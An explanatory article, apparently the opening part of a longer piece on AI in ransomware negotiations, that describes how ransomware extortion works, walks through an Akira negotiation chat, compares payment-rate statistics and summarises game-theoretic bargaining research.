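# AI on both sides of ransomware and extortion negotiations

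## What happens when criminals demand a ransom?

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that nobody can open them without a secret key. The criminals who plant it leave a note offering the key for money, usually in a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin. Many also copy files before encrypting them and threaten to publish the copies, and some have stopped encrypting files and rely on the threat alone. Victims who answer the note, or hire a professional to do so, usually end up haggling with the criminals in a chat window.

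Nearly all of that haggling is typed text, which is why AI can be used for it. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that can write, answer questions, translate and hold a conversation. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses for itself which tools to use, such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account.

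### The attackers

Many attacks involve two parties who have agreed to split the money. In ransomware-as-a-service, a core group writes the malware, runs the website where victims negotiate and holds the decryption keys. Outside attackers, called affiliates, use these tools and services to break into organisations and extort them. Affiliates pay the core group up front, by subscription or with a share of the proceeds, according to a government advisory on the LockBit group from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

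LockBit offers the clearest view of such a partnership, because in 2025 somebody broke into its affiliate website and published the database. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, reconstructs the procedure from that leak, which covers a little over four months. An affiliate registered for a fee of $777, generated a copy of the malware for each target and negotiated with the victim directly. Affiliates usually keep 80% of a ransom and the core group gets 20%. In most schemes the core group collects the ransom first, but LockBit let affiliates collect it and forward the 20%. Affiliates could not unlock victims' files themselves, because LockBit's administrator controlled the decryption programs and released one only after the commission arrived. Even a free test could take hours, or until the next day, because the affiliate had to pass the sample to the "boss".

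The partners also cheat each other. *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Azazel, an affiliate of a group called The Gentlemen, extorted more than two dozen victims. Azazel ran a private site for publishing their data, withheld the proceeds from the core group and stored the stolen files in a long-term vault. A promise from The Gentlemen to delete those files would therefore have given victims little assurance.

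Other attackers belong to no group. Coveware, a firm that advises victims and negotiates for them, calls these attackers lone wolves. They accounted for 17% of the firm's cases in the second quarter of 2026, more than any group, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). In the next quarter their share was 6%, and no named group had a larger one, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). One firm's caseload can be expected to vary this much, so the ranking deserves little weight. There is better evidence that attacks are spread among many attackers. Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reported a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter and more active groups.

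A market of services supports the attackers. Brokers sell access to breached networks, and during 2026 they moved those sales off public forums (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums*). Some groups have separate staff to research victims, negotiate and apply public pressure, and they can hire outside help with languages, data review and legal analysis (Help Net Security, 2026, *Ransomware negotiation tactics have turned into a business process*).

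### Locked systems and stolen data

When attackers lock a company's systems, losses start immediately and grow each day until the company gets a working decryptor or restores its files from backups. The attackers can prove that their decryptor works by unlocking two or three files for free.

Stolen data is a different kind of threat. The harm has yet to happen, and backups can't prevent it. The attackers are selling a promise to delete their copies and keep quiet, which nobody can verify, either when the victim pays or later.

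In double extortion, attackers encrypt a victim's data and also threaten to publish it. In data-only extortion, they encrypt nothing and demand money only for keeping the data private. Both depend on leak sites, where a group names victims and publishes their data, often after a countdown. Being named on a leak site doesn't prove that a victim was breached. Naprys (2026) reported in *Nvidia ransom demand* that a group called The Gentlemen started a countdown against the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, and had shown no proof of a breach with 235 hours left.

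*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) concludes that attackers mostly keep their word when victims pay. The study combined police files with the records of one incident-response firm, a company that investigates break-ins and helps victims recover. Of 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023, 119 ended in payment. Three of the payers never received a decryptor, and eight received one that at first did not work or only partly worked. At least nine faced a further demand after paying, typically because the attackers now said that the first payment had covered only some of the servers. According to the paper, these counts of failures are probably a minimum.

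Criminals have a much worse record on deleting stolen data. When police took over LockBit's servers in February 2024, they found data that the group had promised paying victims it would destroy. Coveware points out that many advisers had recommended payment because they assumed LockBit had a business interest in keeping its word. The firm also describes the theft of customer records from the software company Klue in June 2026. Somebody reportedly paid for the records to be deleted, but a separate criminal group was then found to hold samples of the data and the names of the victims. Coveware sells advice to victims and picks its examples to make a point. Still, its findings are compatible with those of Meurs and colleagues, who could count only what victims had noticed. Victims discover a bad decryptor within days, but a broken promise to delete data may take years to surface.

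Even a working decryptor takes time to run across a large network, and a victim with backups may recover faster from those, according to *Guidance for organisations considering payment in ransomware incidents*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote the guidance with three insurance-industry bodies.

### Who acts for the victim

In practice, the victim's executives decide whether to pay. If the organisation has cyber insurance, they normally call the insurer's hotline first. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) describes what happens next, based on interviews with 69 people in the business, mostly incident responders, insurers and lawyers. The person who answers the hotline typically works for a law firm, and recommends an incident-response firm from a list the insurer has approved in advance, at prices the insurer has already agreed.

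The lawyer, rather than the victim, then often hires the incident-response firm to keep the investigation legally confidential. In the United States, opponents in a lawsuit can demand a company's documents, but lawyers argue that investigations they direct are exempt. The negotiator, who writes to the attackers on the victim's behalf, may come from the same firm or another. One interviewee described a regular arrangement in which one company investigated, a second negotiated and a third made the payment.

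Police and government agencies take part if the victim reports the attack. They can sometimes provide decryption keys that investigators have obtained. Gray and colleagues note that the operation against LockBit yielded about 1,000 keys. A small business without insurance may have none of these people to help and may simply open the link in the ransom note.

### One negotiation from start to finish

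Ransom notes give the victim a way to contact the criminals, which may be email, Telegram or a private web page. In April 2025 a victim of the group Akira followed such a note to a chat page. The site ransomware.live, which tracks extortion groups, has published the conversation, with names removed, as *Negotiation Chat — Akira*.

The victim opened by asking what decryption would cost. Akira welcomed the writer to its "support chat", said it was still listing the data it had taken, and asked whether the writer had permission to negotiate for the organisation. The greeting is a script, and almost the same words open the Akira chat that Meurs and colleagues quote, in which the group later admitted that it had taken no data and wanted $1,000,000 for decryption alone.

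To prove it had stolen the victim's files, Akira then sent a list of them and said it would return any two or three the victim picked. It also offered to unlock two or three encrypted files, but the victim could not easily send any because the attack had locked the machines that held them. The victim instead named some documents from the list, and Akira sent back copies.

Akira offered the victim help with decryption, evidence that it had deleted the data, a report on the weaknesses it had found, a promise not to publish or sell the data, and a promise not to attack again. The victim could buy some of these or all of them for $600,000, a price Akira set after telling the victim that it was reading the organisation's financial papers. Ransom demands are commonly between 1% and 5% of a victim's yearly revenue, according to *Ransomware negotiations* (2026) by Intel 471, a company that sells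 intelligence on cybercrime.

Possibly some days later, the victim asked for only deletion and silence, without the decryptor. Akira wanted $320,000. The victim offered $35,000, saying it had no insurance, and Akira told it to be serious. Further offers of $95,000, $155,000 and $160,000 brought Akira down to $260,000, then $220,000, then $200,000. Akira then refused to go lower, saying "Take it or leave it." The victim offered $180,000 without success, then agreed to $200,000.

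The site records this as a fall from $600,000 to $200,000, or two thirds, but the first price included the decryptor and the last did not. The price of what the victim bought fell from $320,000 to $200,000, a discount of 37.5%. Comparisons of opening and final figures across many cases can be misleading for the same reason.

Payment was delayed because the victim was waiting for its bank. Once the victim had bought the bitcoin, it sent $500 as a test, and Akira confirmed receipt. Before sending the rest, the victim asked for a video of the deletion, and Akira offered a "deletion log" instead. After the victim paid, Akira sent a small archive, some advice about passwords and backups, and good wishes for the future. The victim had paid $200,000, and the document it received as evidence of the deletion was Akira's own account.

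A second ransomware.live entry titled *Negotiation Chat — Akira* records another chat, from 2026, that ended without a deal. Akira first demanded $5,000,000. When the victim asked for a discount, Akira said there was none because the victim's insurance covered that amount, but in the same message offered to accept $4,500,000 if the victim paid within 36 hours. The lower price was still open the following week. Intel 471 notes that attackers often extend their deadlines this way, and that talks typically last from several days to a week or two.

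This victim kept asking for time, saying that its bosses were away for the weekend, then that the board had to meet, then that there was a holiday. Akira unlocked test files twice and answered questions about how fast its decryptor ran. When the victim asked for a price without the decryptor, Akira quoted $1,200,000 and soon lowered it to $1,150,000. After yet another delay, it put the victim's name on its leak site and offered to take the post down in return for an agreement. The transcript ends there and doesn't show whether the bosses were really away or a negotiator made up the excuse.

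In *Preliminary Insights in the Language of Extortion in Ransomware Dialogues*, Cerutti, Giacomin and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to label each message in a public collection of ransom negotiation transcripts by what the writer was doing, then checked the output by hand. The negotiations share a common pattern. Instructions and disclosures dominate the opening, arguments about price and fairness take over in the middle, and confirmations and practical details return towards the end. Public transcripts come mostly from prominent groups, so smaller operators may behave differently.

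### From fixed prices to stolen data

Until about 2016, ransomware attackers mostly demanded a fixed and fairly small sum, so there was little to negotiate. One study that Meurs and colleagues cite traced some $16 million in ransoms to 19,750 likely victims, around $850 each. Haggling takes time, so it makes sense for an attacker only when the victim can pay much more than that. As groups turned to larger organisations, they opened with high demands and left room to come down.

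In November 2019 the group Maze added the second threat by publishing data from the security company Allied Universal, and leak sites then spread. In early 2021 the group Cl0p dropped encryption. It exploited an unknown flaw in Accellion's file-transfer software, copied data from more than 100 organisations that used it and sent each one a demand. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) recounts four more campaigns that Cl0p ran on the same plan, the latest in 2025 against users of Oracle's business software. Other groups have found simpler methods. The Silent Ransom Group phones law firms, posing as their IT support, and has sent people into offices to copy files.

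Attackers still encrypted files in 68% of Coveware's cases in the last quarter of 2025, and they stole data in 94%. Attacks that only steal data are cheap to run, but fewer victims now pay because they have learned not to rely on attackers' promises to delete the data. Coveware expects some groups to return to encrypting systems for that reason.

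## How many victims pay, and how much?

Recent estimates of the share of ransomware victims who pay range from about 20% to 48%. Estimates of the typical payment range from about $60,000 to $769,000. Victims usually prefer to keep quiet, so nobody has a complete list of payments, and each organisation that publishes figures sees a different part of the market.

### Who counts what

Coveware counts the incidents its own staff worked on. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports the latest figures from GuidePoint Security, another firm that negotiates for victims and counts its own cases. Sophos (2026), which sells security software, surveyed organisations hit by ransomware. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, police forces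 and insurance brokers.

The company Chainalysis instead tracks the payments themselves. Bitcoin payments appear on a public ledger, the blockchain, which records the amount and the receiving address but no names. According to SANS, a security training organisation, Chainalysis collects attackers' addresses from ransom notes, dark-web posts and incident-response firms. It can then add up the payments to those addresses, as it did for 2025 in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026).

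| Source and period | Whom it covers | Share that paid | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware, Q3 2026 | Its own cases | Just over 20% | $1,025,278 | $400,000 |
| Coveware, Q2 2026 | Its own cases | 15% of data-only cases | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |
| GuidePoint, Q3 2026, from Hinton | 29 negotiation clients | Just under 21% | $321,000 | – |
| Verizon, October 2024 to November 2025 | Cases from many contributors | 31% | – | $139,875 |
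| Chainalysis, 2025 | Blockchain traces and leak-site claims | Perhaps 28% | – | $59,556 |
| Sophos, 2026 survey | Respondents whose data attackers had encrypted | 48% | – | $769,000 |

Coveware wrote that nearly 80% of incidents in the third quarter ended without payment, but the figure appears in a passage about data-only extortion, so it may not describe all the firm's cases. Coveware also said that its overall and data-only payment rates both rose slightly from the second quarter, when the overall rate was the lowest it had recorded.

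### Why the rates disagree

Sophos's 48% looks like an outlier mainly because it covers only the attacks in which criminals encrypted data, which were 56% of those in the survey. Victims with encrypted data therefore paid in about 27% of all the attacks (48% of 56%). That 27% is close to Verizon's 31% and Chainalysis's 28%, and the full share would be a little higher if some victims paid over stolen data alone. Some of the agreement is probably luck, since the three sources cover different victims and different months.

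The trends in payment rates are harder to reconcile. Coveware describes rates near historic lows, and Verizon also reports a decline. Sophos found almost no change, with 48% paying, compared with a four-year average of roughly 50%. Data-only cases may explain part of the difference. Victims in these cases rarely pay, which lowers Coveware's overall rate, but Sophos's 48% excludes them.

Oddly, the firms hired to negotiate report the lowest payment rates. GuidePoint says its cases skew towards severe attacks, in which victims are more likely to consider paying, and that many of its clients have insurance. Both should make its rate higher than average. Professional help may lower the rate by letting more clients recover without the attackers, or by teaching them how little a promise to delete data is worth. None of these sources tests that explanation.

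GuidePoint's sample is also tiny. About six of its 29 clients paid in the third quarter of 2026, compared with nine of 18 a year earlier. One more payer would have raised the 2026 rate from 21% to 24%. The 95% confidence intervals are about 10% to 38% for the 2026 rate and 29% to 71% for the earlier one. They overlap, so the drop is suggestive but could be partly chance. The mean payment rose by 34% over the same year, from $240,000 to $321,000, but with about six payers, one large client could account for the increase.

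Chainalysis says only that the share of victims paying "potentially" reached 28%. It attributes that share to a 50% rise in claimed victims while payments stayed roughly flat, so the figure seems to depend on how many victims the criminals say they have.

### What a few large payments do to an average

The mean payment is the total paid divided by the number of payers. The median is the middle payment when all are ranked by size. A few huge payments can raise the mean a lot without changing the median.

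Coveware reported that the mean payment rose 176% from the previous quarter to $1,880,612 in the second quarter of 2026, while the median halved to $150,000. It attributes the rise in the mean to a handful of very large payments over stolen data, driven largely by the Silent Ransom Group's campaign against law firms.

The number of payments behind these figures was probably small. Coveware breaks down its second-quarter cases by industry and company size, and every percentage in that breakdown matches a whole number of cases out of 99. For example, 17.2% is 17 of 99, and 35.4% is 35 of 99. This suggests there were about 99 cases. If a fifth of those clients paid, there were about 20 payments.

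Suppose exactly 20 victims paid. A mean of $1,880,612 then implies a total of $37.6 million. If 16 of them paid $150,000 each, or $2.4 million in total, the other four must have paid about $8.8 million each. The real payments surely varied more, but they must have followed a similar pattern to produce the two figures. An executive who budgeted $1.9 million because that was "the average ransom" would have been planning for a payment that very few of Coveware's clients made.

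Both trends reversed in the third quarter, when the mean fell by 45% and the median rose by 167%, to $400,000. Coveware interprets this as a split market, in which attackers press mid-sized companies for more while large ones refuse multimillion-dollar demands. That may be right, but with about 20 payments in a quarter, the median depends on the tenth and eleventh largest, and a slightly different set of payers could change it substantially.

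*Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) summarises a report by the security company Check Point that gives the same 45% fall and 167% rise, and a median of $400,000. These figures almost certainly come from Coveware, so they add no independent support.

Typical payments differ between sources for the same reason that payment rates do. Sophos's respondents include organisations with thousands of employees, and its median payment was $769,000, down from $1 million a year earlier. Sophos also found that 48% of payments were $1 million or more, which leaves only about 2% between the median and $1 million. That share is oddly small, and respondents may have been rounding. Chainalysis's median is far lower, possibly because its traces pick up small victims who never hire a negotiator.

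The median ransom payment tracked by Chainalysis rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* attributes the rise to gangs concentrating on larger victims, but Corsin Camichel, founder of the tracking service eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that attackers were shifting towards small and medium-sized companies.

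### How much money changes hands

Chainalysis traced $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025, 8% less than the $892 million it now counts for 2024. That drop may disappear as its analysts link more addresses to attackers, which raised the 2024 total from a first estimate of $813 million. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million. The first estimate for 2025 was very slightly higher than the first estimate for 2024.

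All these totals are too low by an unknown amount. Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, says tracing firms report only what they can establish with at least 99% accuracy. This keeps false matches rare but leaves many real payments uncounted.

The US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN (2025), counted 4,194 ransomware incidents and more than $2.1 billion in payments between 2022 and 2024, using reports that banks and other financial institutions file about suspicious transactions. Both peaked in 2023, at 1,512 incidents and about $1.1 billion. FinCEN's data can't give a payment rate either, because a bank has little reason to file a report about a customer who refused to pay.

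### How many victims the groups list

The number of claimed victims is rising quickly. Check Point counted 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026, while GuidePoint found 2,760 on leak sites and the research site Comparitech found 2,627. Each total was a record.

All three firms count the names that criminals post on leak sites, not the attacks themselves. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) describes monitoring more than 70 such sites. The firms' totals probably differ because they follow slightly different sets of sites, notice new sites at different times, and have different rules for counting a victim who appears twice, though they don't explain the gaps case by case.

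GuidePoint counted more victims than Check Point in the second quarter, 2,279 against 2,139 in Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026), but Check Point counted more in the third. Check Point's count therefore grew 32% between the two quarters, and GuidePoint's grew 21%. Check Point and Comparitech rank Qilin as the busiest group, while GuidePoint puts The Gentlemen narrowly ahead. For August alone, Palmer's *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* (2026) reports 1,073 victims in data from the security firm NCC, compared with Check Point's 1,042.

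These gaps of a few per cent matter much less than the errors all the counts share. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the named organisations had confirmed only 247 of the 2,627 claimed attacks Comparitech counted, or 9%. Many of the rest are presumably real, since a victim has little to gain from confirming an attack, but others are doubtful or old. The incident-response firm Arete told Chainalysis that in 2025 several groups reposted old victims or copied names from rivals' sites. Pogorelec notes that the group DeadLock posted most of its victims in a single batch in July 2026, apparently from earlier attacks. A listing also doesn't show how much harm an attack did. Google Cloud notes that FunkSec, the busiest leak site at the turn of 2025, seems to have posted mostly minor thefts from websites.

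One break-in can also lead to several listed victims. The Gentlemen group attacked MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, in June 2026, and MIP paid to have its stolen data deleted. According to Comparitech's Rebecca Moody, the group has since begun listing MIP's clients to extort them too.

### Why payments divided by listings is not a payment rate

GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) reports payment and victim counts for the Qilin group, using payment traces from the blockchain company TRM Labs. Dividing payments by victims may not give a reliable payment rate.

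In the first half of 2025, Qilin received 65 traced payments and listed 326 victims, a ratio of 20%. In the first half of 2026, it received 43 traced payments and listed 659 victims, a ratio of 6.5%. The traced total fell less sharply, from $26.8 million to $19.9 million, because the average payment rose from $413,000 to $463,000.

The share of Qilin's victims who paid may differ from 6.5%. Groups often remove a victim who pays, or never list one who pays early, so most payers may be missing from the 659 listed victims. If all 43 were missing, 6.1% of 702 victims would have paid. Untraced payments would raise the share. If TRM had traced only half of the payments and all payers were missing from the list, there would be 86 payers among 745 victims, or 11.5%. The ratio is also inexact because payments in one half-year can come from attacks in the half-year before.

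The fall in the ratio is more informative than its level. To keep the ratio at 20% in 2026, Qilin would have needed about 131 traced payments, three times the 43 that TRM found. Tracing firms find more payments later, but Chainalysis's revision for 2024 added only about 10%, so late tracing alone is unlikely to account for the fall. The ratio could also have fallen because Qilin has started to list minor victims it would once have ignored. GuidePoint's explanation is that more of Qilin's attacks now fail to destroy backups or encrypt the whole network, so fewer victims need to pay.

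Akira's income fell much further, from over $42 million across 78 traced payments in the first half of 2025 to $8.7 million across 39 a year later. GuidePoint's report gives Akira's average payment in the earlier period as $413,000, but $42 million divided by 78 is about $538,000. The $413,000 figure is Qilin's average, probably copied by mistake.

Akira's decline is weak evidence that victims have become less willing to pay, because the group broke into fewer networks and so had fewer victims to extort. In 2025 its affiliates got into hundreds of networks with passwords stolen through a flaw in SonicWall's remote-access equipment. GuidePoint saw no campaign on that scale from Akira in 2026.

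### More names on leak sites, fewer payments

Falling payment rates may help explain rising victim counts. A speaker in SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less* suggested that leak-site posts may increase because attackers have more threats to carry out when fewer victims pay.

A fall in the payment rate can greatly increase the number of victims listed. Suppose that groups attack 1,000 organisations and list only those that refuse to pay. If half of the victims pay, the groups list 500. If 20% pay, they list 800, which is 60% more from the same number of attacks. A fall from 30% to 20% would raise the listings by only 14%.

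Refusals to pay can't plausibly explain the whole rise in listings. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, listings grew by 61% in Comparitech's count and 75% in GuidePoint's. To produce a 75% rise without any extra attacks, the payment rate would have to fall from about 54% to 20% in a year, and only GuidePoint's handful of clients shows a drop close to that. Attackers almost certainly hit more organisations as well, and Coker mentions AI as one possible cause.

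Criminals are attacking more often even though fewer victims pay. Chainalysis credits the lower payment rate to better incident response, closer attention from regulators and police action against ransomware groups. Some campaigns now earn very little. GuidePoint has not confirmed any payments from Cl0p's latest campaign, in which the group had named about 71 victims by late September 2026.

But breaking in has become cheaper. Darkweb IQ, a company that monitors criminal markets, told Chainalysis that the average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Powerful access to a large company still costs much more, and attackers have other expenses. Even so, an affiliate who collects one payment at Chainalysis's 2025 median of $59,556 and gives 20% to the core group keeps enough to buy access to more than 100 networks at the average price.

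## What decides whether a deal is reached, and at what price?

An attacker with cheap access to a hundred networks can profit even if very few victims pay. Whether a particular victim pays depends mainly on how much paying would save it and whether the attacker will accept less than that.

### The most a victim would pay

A victim's reservation price is the most it would pay. For example, suppose an outage costs a hypothetical company $100,000 a day. The company can rebuild its systems in 20 days without a decryptor or in 8 days with one. The decryptor has a 90% chance of working, and paying adds $100,000 in legal and other costs. A working decryptor saves 12 days, or $1,200,000, so the expected saving is $1,080,000. Subtracting the extra costs leaves a reservation price of $980,000. This assumes that a bad decryptor wastes no time. If engineers lost three days on one before giving up, the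 reservation price would fall by $30,000.

Good backups lower the company's reservation price far more than skilled haggling could. If the company could restore its own systems in 10 days, a decryptor would save only two days, and its reservation price would fall to $80,000.

Attackers also have a reservation price, the least they would accept. Sending a decryptor costs them almost nothing, but a group that accepts small sums will soon get only small offers. If this group's limit is $300,000, any price between that and $980,000 leaves both sides better off than walking away. Bargaining theorists call this range the zone of possible agreement. The range is empty for the company with good backups, so no negotiator could find a price that suits both sides.

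Neither side knows the other's limit. Attackers use stolen financial records and insurance documents to estimate the most a victim will pay. A victim can use the group's earlier cases to estimate the least the attackers will accept, and professional negotiators sell knowledge of those cases as part of their service.

### What delay does to the price

The company's engineers are rebuilding its systems anyway, so a decryptor that arrives a day later saves one day less. Each day of talks therefore takes $90,000 off the company's reservation price (a day's losses times the 90% chance of success). After 11 days, no payment is worth making.

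Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware Negotiation*, built a model around this shrinking value. The attacker names a price, then the two sides take turns accepting the other's offer or making a counteroffer. Each round takes a fixed time, during which the victim's losses grow. To find the price, they work backwards from the last round in which a deal is still possible.

Applied to the invented company, with one round a day and with each side knowing the other's limit, the method gives these prices:

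| Day | Who names the price | Most the victim would pay | Price named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Attacker | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| 6 | Victim | $440,000 | $350,000 |
| 5 | Attacker | $530,000 | $440,000 |
| 4 | Victim | $620,000 | $440,000 |
| 3 | Attacker | $710,000 | $530,000 |
| 2 | Victim | $800,000 | $530,000 |
| 1 | Attacker | $890,000 | $620,000 |

Day 7 is the last day on which a deal is possible, because by day 8 the victim would pay at most $260,000 and the attacker wants at least $300,000. The attacker can therefore demand $350,000 on day 7, which is all that a deal is still worth to the victim. On day 6 the victim has to offer the same amount, since the attacker could get it by waiting. On day 5 the attacker can ask for $90,000 more, because refusing would cost the victim another day of outage. The same reasoning leads back to an opening demand of $620,000, which the victim accepts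 at once. It could pay $530,000 a day later, but the extra day of outage would cost it the $90,000 it saved.

If the victim knew that the attacker would accept $100,000, a deal would remain possible until day 9 and the opening price would be $530,000. So attackers gain from seeming ready to walk away.

In the model, neither side haggles when both have full information. Real talks drag on because each side is unsure of the other's limits. Under that uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues advise the victim to accept immediately any opening demand below half of its total expected losses, since a patient attacker would get at least roughly half from a well-informed victim. This advice is risky in practice because accepting the first price reveals that the victim might have paid more, and the attacker could then make a second demand, which the model does not allow.

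### When the attacker guesses wrong

In *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation*, Ryan, Fokker and colleagues (2021) used a simpler game, adapted from the economist Reinhard Selten's model of kidnapping, to study why attackers haggle at all. The attacker makes one demand, the victim makes one counteroffer, and the attacker either accepts it or ends the negotiation.

A low counteroffer risks offending the attacker. The chance of acceptance is the counteroffer divided by the demand, raised to the power *a*, which represents the attacker's aggression. Offering half the demand succeeds half the time when *a* is 1 and about 3% of the time when *a* is 5. The victim should offer at most *a*/(1 + *a*) of the data's value to the victim times the chance that the decryptor works, and should pay the full demand if it is lower than that.

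An attacker who knew exactly what the data was worth would do best to refuse all haggling, because it could demand the most the victim would pay and always get it. But attackers have to guess. Guessing too low loses them some money, while guessing too high may lead them to reject the victim's best offer and lose the deal. Ryan and colleagues calculate that the most profitable level of aggression in bargaining is 4.68. At that level, an attacker who overestimates the data's value by 25% loses the deal about 65% of the time. Either doubling or halving the level reduces the attacker's expected profit from about 30% of the data's value to 28%, so the attacker has some room for error in choosing it.

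Ryan and colleagues rightly warn against taking the model's single exchange of offers literally. In the 2025 Akira chat, the victim answered a demand for $320,000 with $35,000. In the model, at an aggression of 4.68, Akira would have accepted that offer about one time in 30,000 and otherwise left for good. Instead, the two sides kept talking and reached a deal. Attackers can reject an offer without ending the talks, so a low first bid is much safer than in the model.

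### Evidence from 481 attacks and 237 chats

Meurs and colleagues tested ideas like these on real cases. Their lead author works for the Dutch police. They divide a negotiation into six stages:

1. The attacker decides whether to negotiate or set a fixed price.
2. The victim decides whether to reply.
3. The attacker decides whether to offer a discount.
4. The attacker decides how large the discount will be.
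5. The victim decides whether to pay.
6. After a payment, the attacker decides whether to keep its word or ask for more.

They then looked for factors that were associated with each outcome in the first five stages. Their main dataset is the 481 attacks described in the first section, a quarter of which ended in payment. They also analysed 237 published chats with 23 groups. Two thirds of those chats were with Akira, LockBit 3.0, Conti or REvil.

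Meurs and colleagues call their central finding the pricing paradox. Victims paid more often after a high opening demand and a discount than when the attacker set a low, fixed price, especially one below €10,000. The researchers think this is because the two kinds of attack mostly hit different victims. Attackers who set a fixed price tend to hit many small organisations with little effort. Attackers who negotiate have usually picked a victim with money, and by the time such a victim gets a discount, it has already shown that it needs something. A second explanation is that €400,000 feels like a bargain after a demand for €1 million.

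The paper's counts favour the explanation based on different victims. One table sorts 87 cases by opening demand and discount. Victims paid in 22 of the 27 cases (81%) with demands between €10,000 and €100,000, in 24 of 32 (75%) up to €1 million, in 12 of 20 (60%) up to €10 million, and in 3 of 7 above that. Once the two sides were bargaining, victims facing higher opening demands paid less often. Victims with bigger discounts didn't pay more often either. Fourteen of the 16 with discounts of up to a quarter paid, compared with 10 of the 17 with discounts above three quarters. These groups are small, but neither pattern suggests that starting high and coming down gets more victims to pay.

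**Backups.** Victims with fully working backups were much less likely to negotiate, to get a discount or to pay. Partial or ruined backups gave no detectable benefit over having none. This fits the result for the invented company, whose reservation price fell by 92% when it could restore its own files. Meurs and colleagues had expected well-prepared victims to win discounts more often because they could hold out, but most of these victims seem not to have negotiated.

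**Insurance.** Insured victims were not detectably more likely to negotiate or to pay. This is only weak evidence against the common complaint that insurance encourages ransoms, because the payment estimate is so imprecise that a large effect in either direction would also fit. One suggested explanation is that insurance covers lost revenue as well as ransoms, so it makes both paying and refusing cheaper. Insured victims' discounts were roughly a fifth smaller, other things equal.

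Victims who had help from an incident-response firm were far more likely to negotiate and to get a discount, but their discounts weren't detectably larger and they were no more likely to pay. Part of the difference may come from record-keeping. Before duplicates were removed, 116 of the cases came from an incident-response firm's own files, and a firm that handles negotiations will record them better than a police officer who takes a report. Victims may also hire help because they have already decided to negotiate.

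**Stolen data.** Attackers were more willing to negotiate when they had stolen data as well as encrypting it, but then gave smaller discounts.

### Do longer talks help?

The two datasets seem to disagree about long negotiations. In the 481 incidents, talks that lasted more days were more likely to produce a discount but less likely to end in payment. In the 237 chats, longer conversations were more likely to produce both:

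| Messages in the chat | Chats | Attacker gave a discount | Victim paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 43 | 0% | 0% |
| 11–25 | 44 | 23% | 5% |
| 26–50 | 65 | 46% | 20% |
| 51–100 | 63 | 73% | 44% |
| More than 100 | 22 | 86% | 45% |

The difference is probably mainly because one dataset counts days and the other counts messages. A victim that is quietly restoring from backups may write every few days to ask for more time, so the negotiation lasts a long time but has few messages and ends without payment. A victim that badly needs its files may exchange 80 messages in three days.

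Payment also adds messages, which partly explains why chats that end in payment are longer. A victim who agrees to pay has to ask for a bitcoin address, send a test amount and confirm the transfer, and often needs help with the decryptor. Many of the shortest chats must come from victims who looked at the demand and left, almost certainly without paying. Unlike the message counts, the analysis of the 481 incidents separates victims who negotiated from those who didn't.

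Longer negotiations might go with lower payments because a victim's reservation price falls over time. The reservation price of the company in the earlier example falls by $90,000 a day, so by the second week it has little reason to pay. But a victim with a low reservation price will also stall from the start, in which case the low reservation price explains both the delay and the low payment. Meurs and colleagues say their analysis can't separate these explanations. To learn whether delay itself lowers payments, a researcher would need cases in which something unrelated to the victim's situation lengthened the talks, such as an attacker's server failing for a week.

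In the chats, the number of messages was by far the best predictor of payment, and the size of the discount added nothing to the prediction beyond message count. The estimated effect of message count is extremely uncertain, though, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 5.5 to 500. The finding could also mislead a negotiator who took it as advice, since adding pointless messages to a chat would presumably achieve nothing.

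Victims paid in about a third of the published chats with Akira, Conti and REvil, but in only 3 of 45 with LockBit 3.0, which rarely gave discounts. Meurs and colleagues consider LockBit's rigidity a mistake. They may be right, but the chats may not be representative because they include only those that somebody chose to publish.

### Does the attacker deliver?

In Zhang and colleagues' model, releasing the files to the victim costs the attacker slightly more than deleting them, so an attacker with no reputation to protect will delete them even after being paid. The victim can predict this, so it won't pay. If future victims can find out whether the attacker kept its word, an attacker that cheats will lose later ransoms. Paying then makes sense whenever the price is below both what the data is worth and what the victim can afford.

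Decryptors suit this arrangement because victims find out quickly whether they work. In one case from 2020 in the files of Meurs and colleagues, a manufacturer bargained a demand of €38,000 down to €22,000 in a day and received one of the three keys it needed. It got the other two without paying more, by telling the attacker how badly non-delivery would hurt its reputation. Another victim paid €300,000 after two hours of talks, waited two more days for a working key and was down for nine days in total. (The authors altered the sums slightly to protect the victims.)

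Attackers kept their word with most payers. In three cases, they cut contact as soon as they had the money and never supplied a decryptor. One organisation paid €10,000, and the attacker then claimed that this was the price per server and demanded about €1.3 million. The organisation refused and spent €2.5–3.5 million on recovery. Most victims who faced repeat demands had no usable backups. Their files were still locked, so their reservation price was still high, and the attacker now knew that they would pay.

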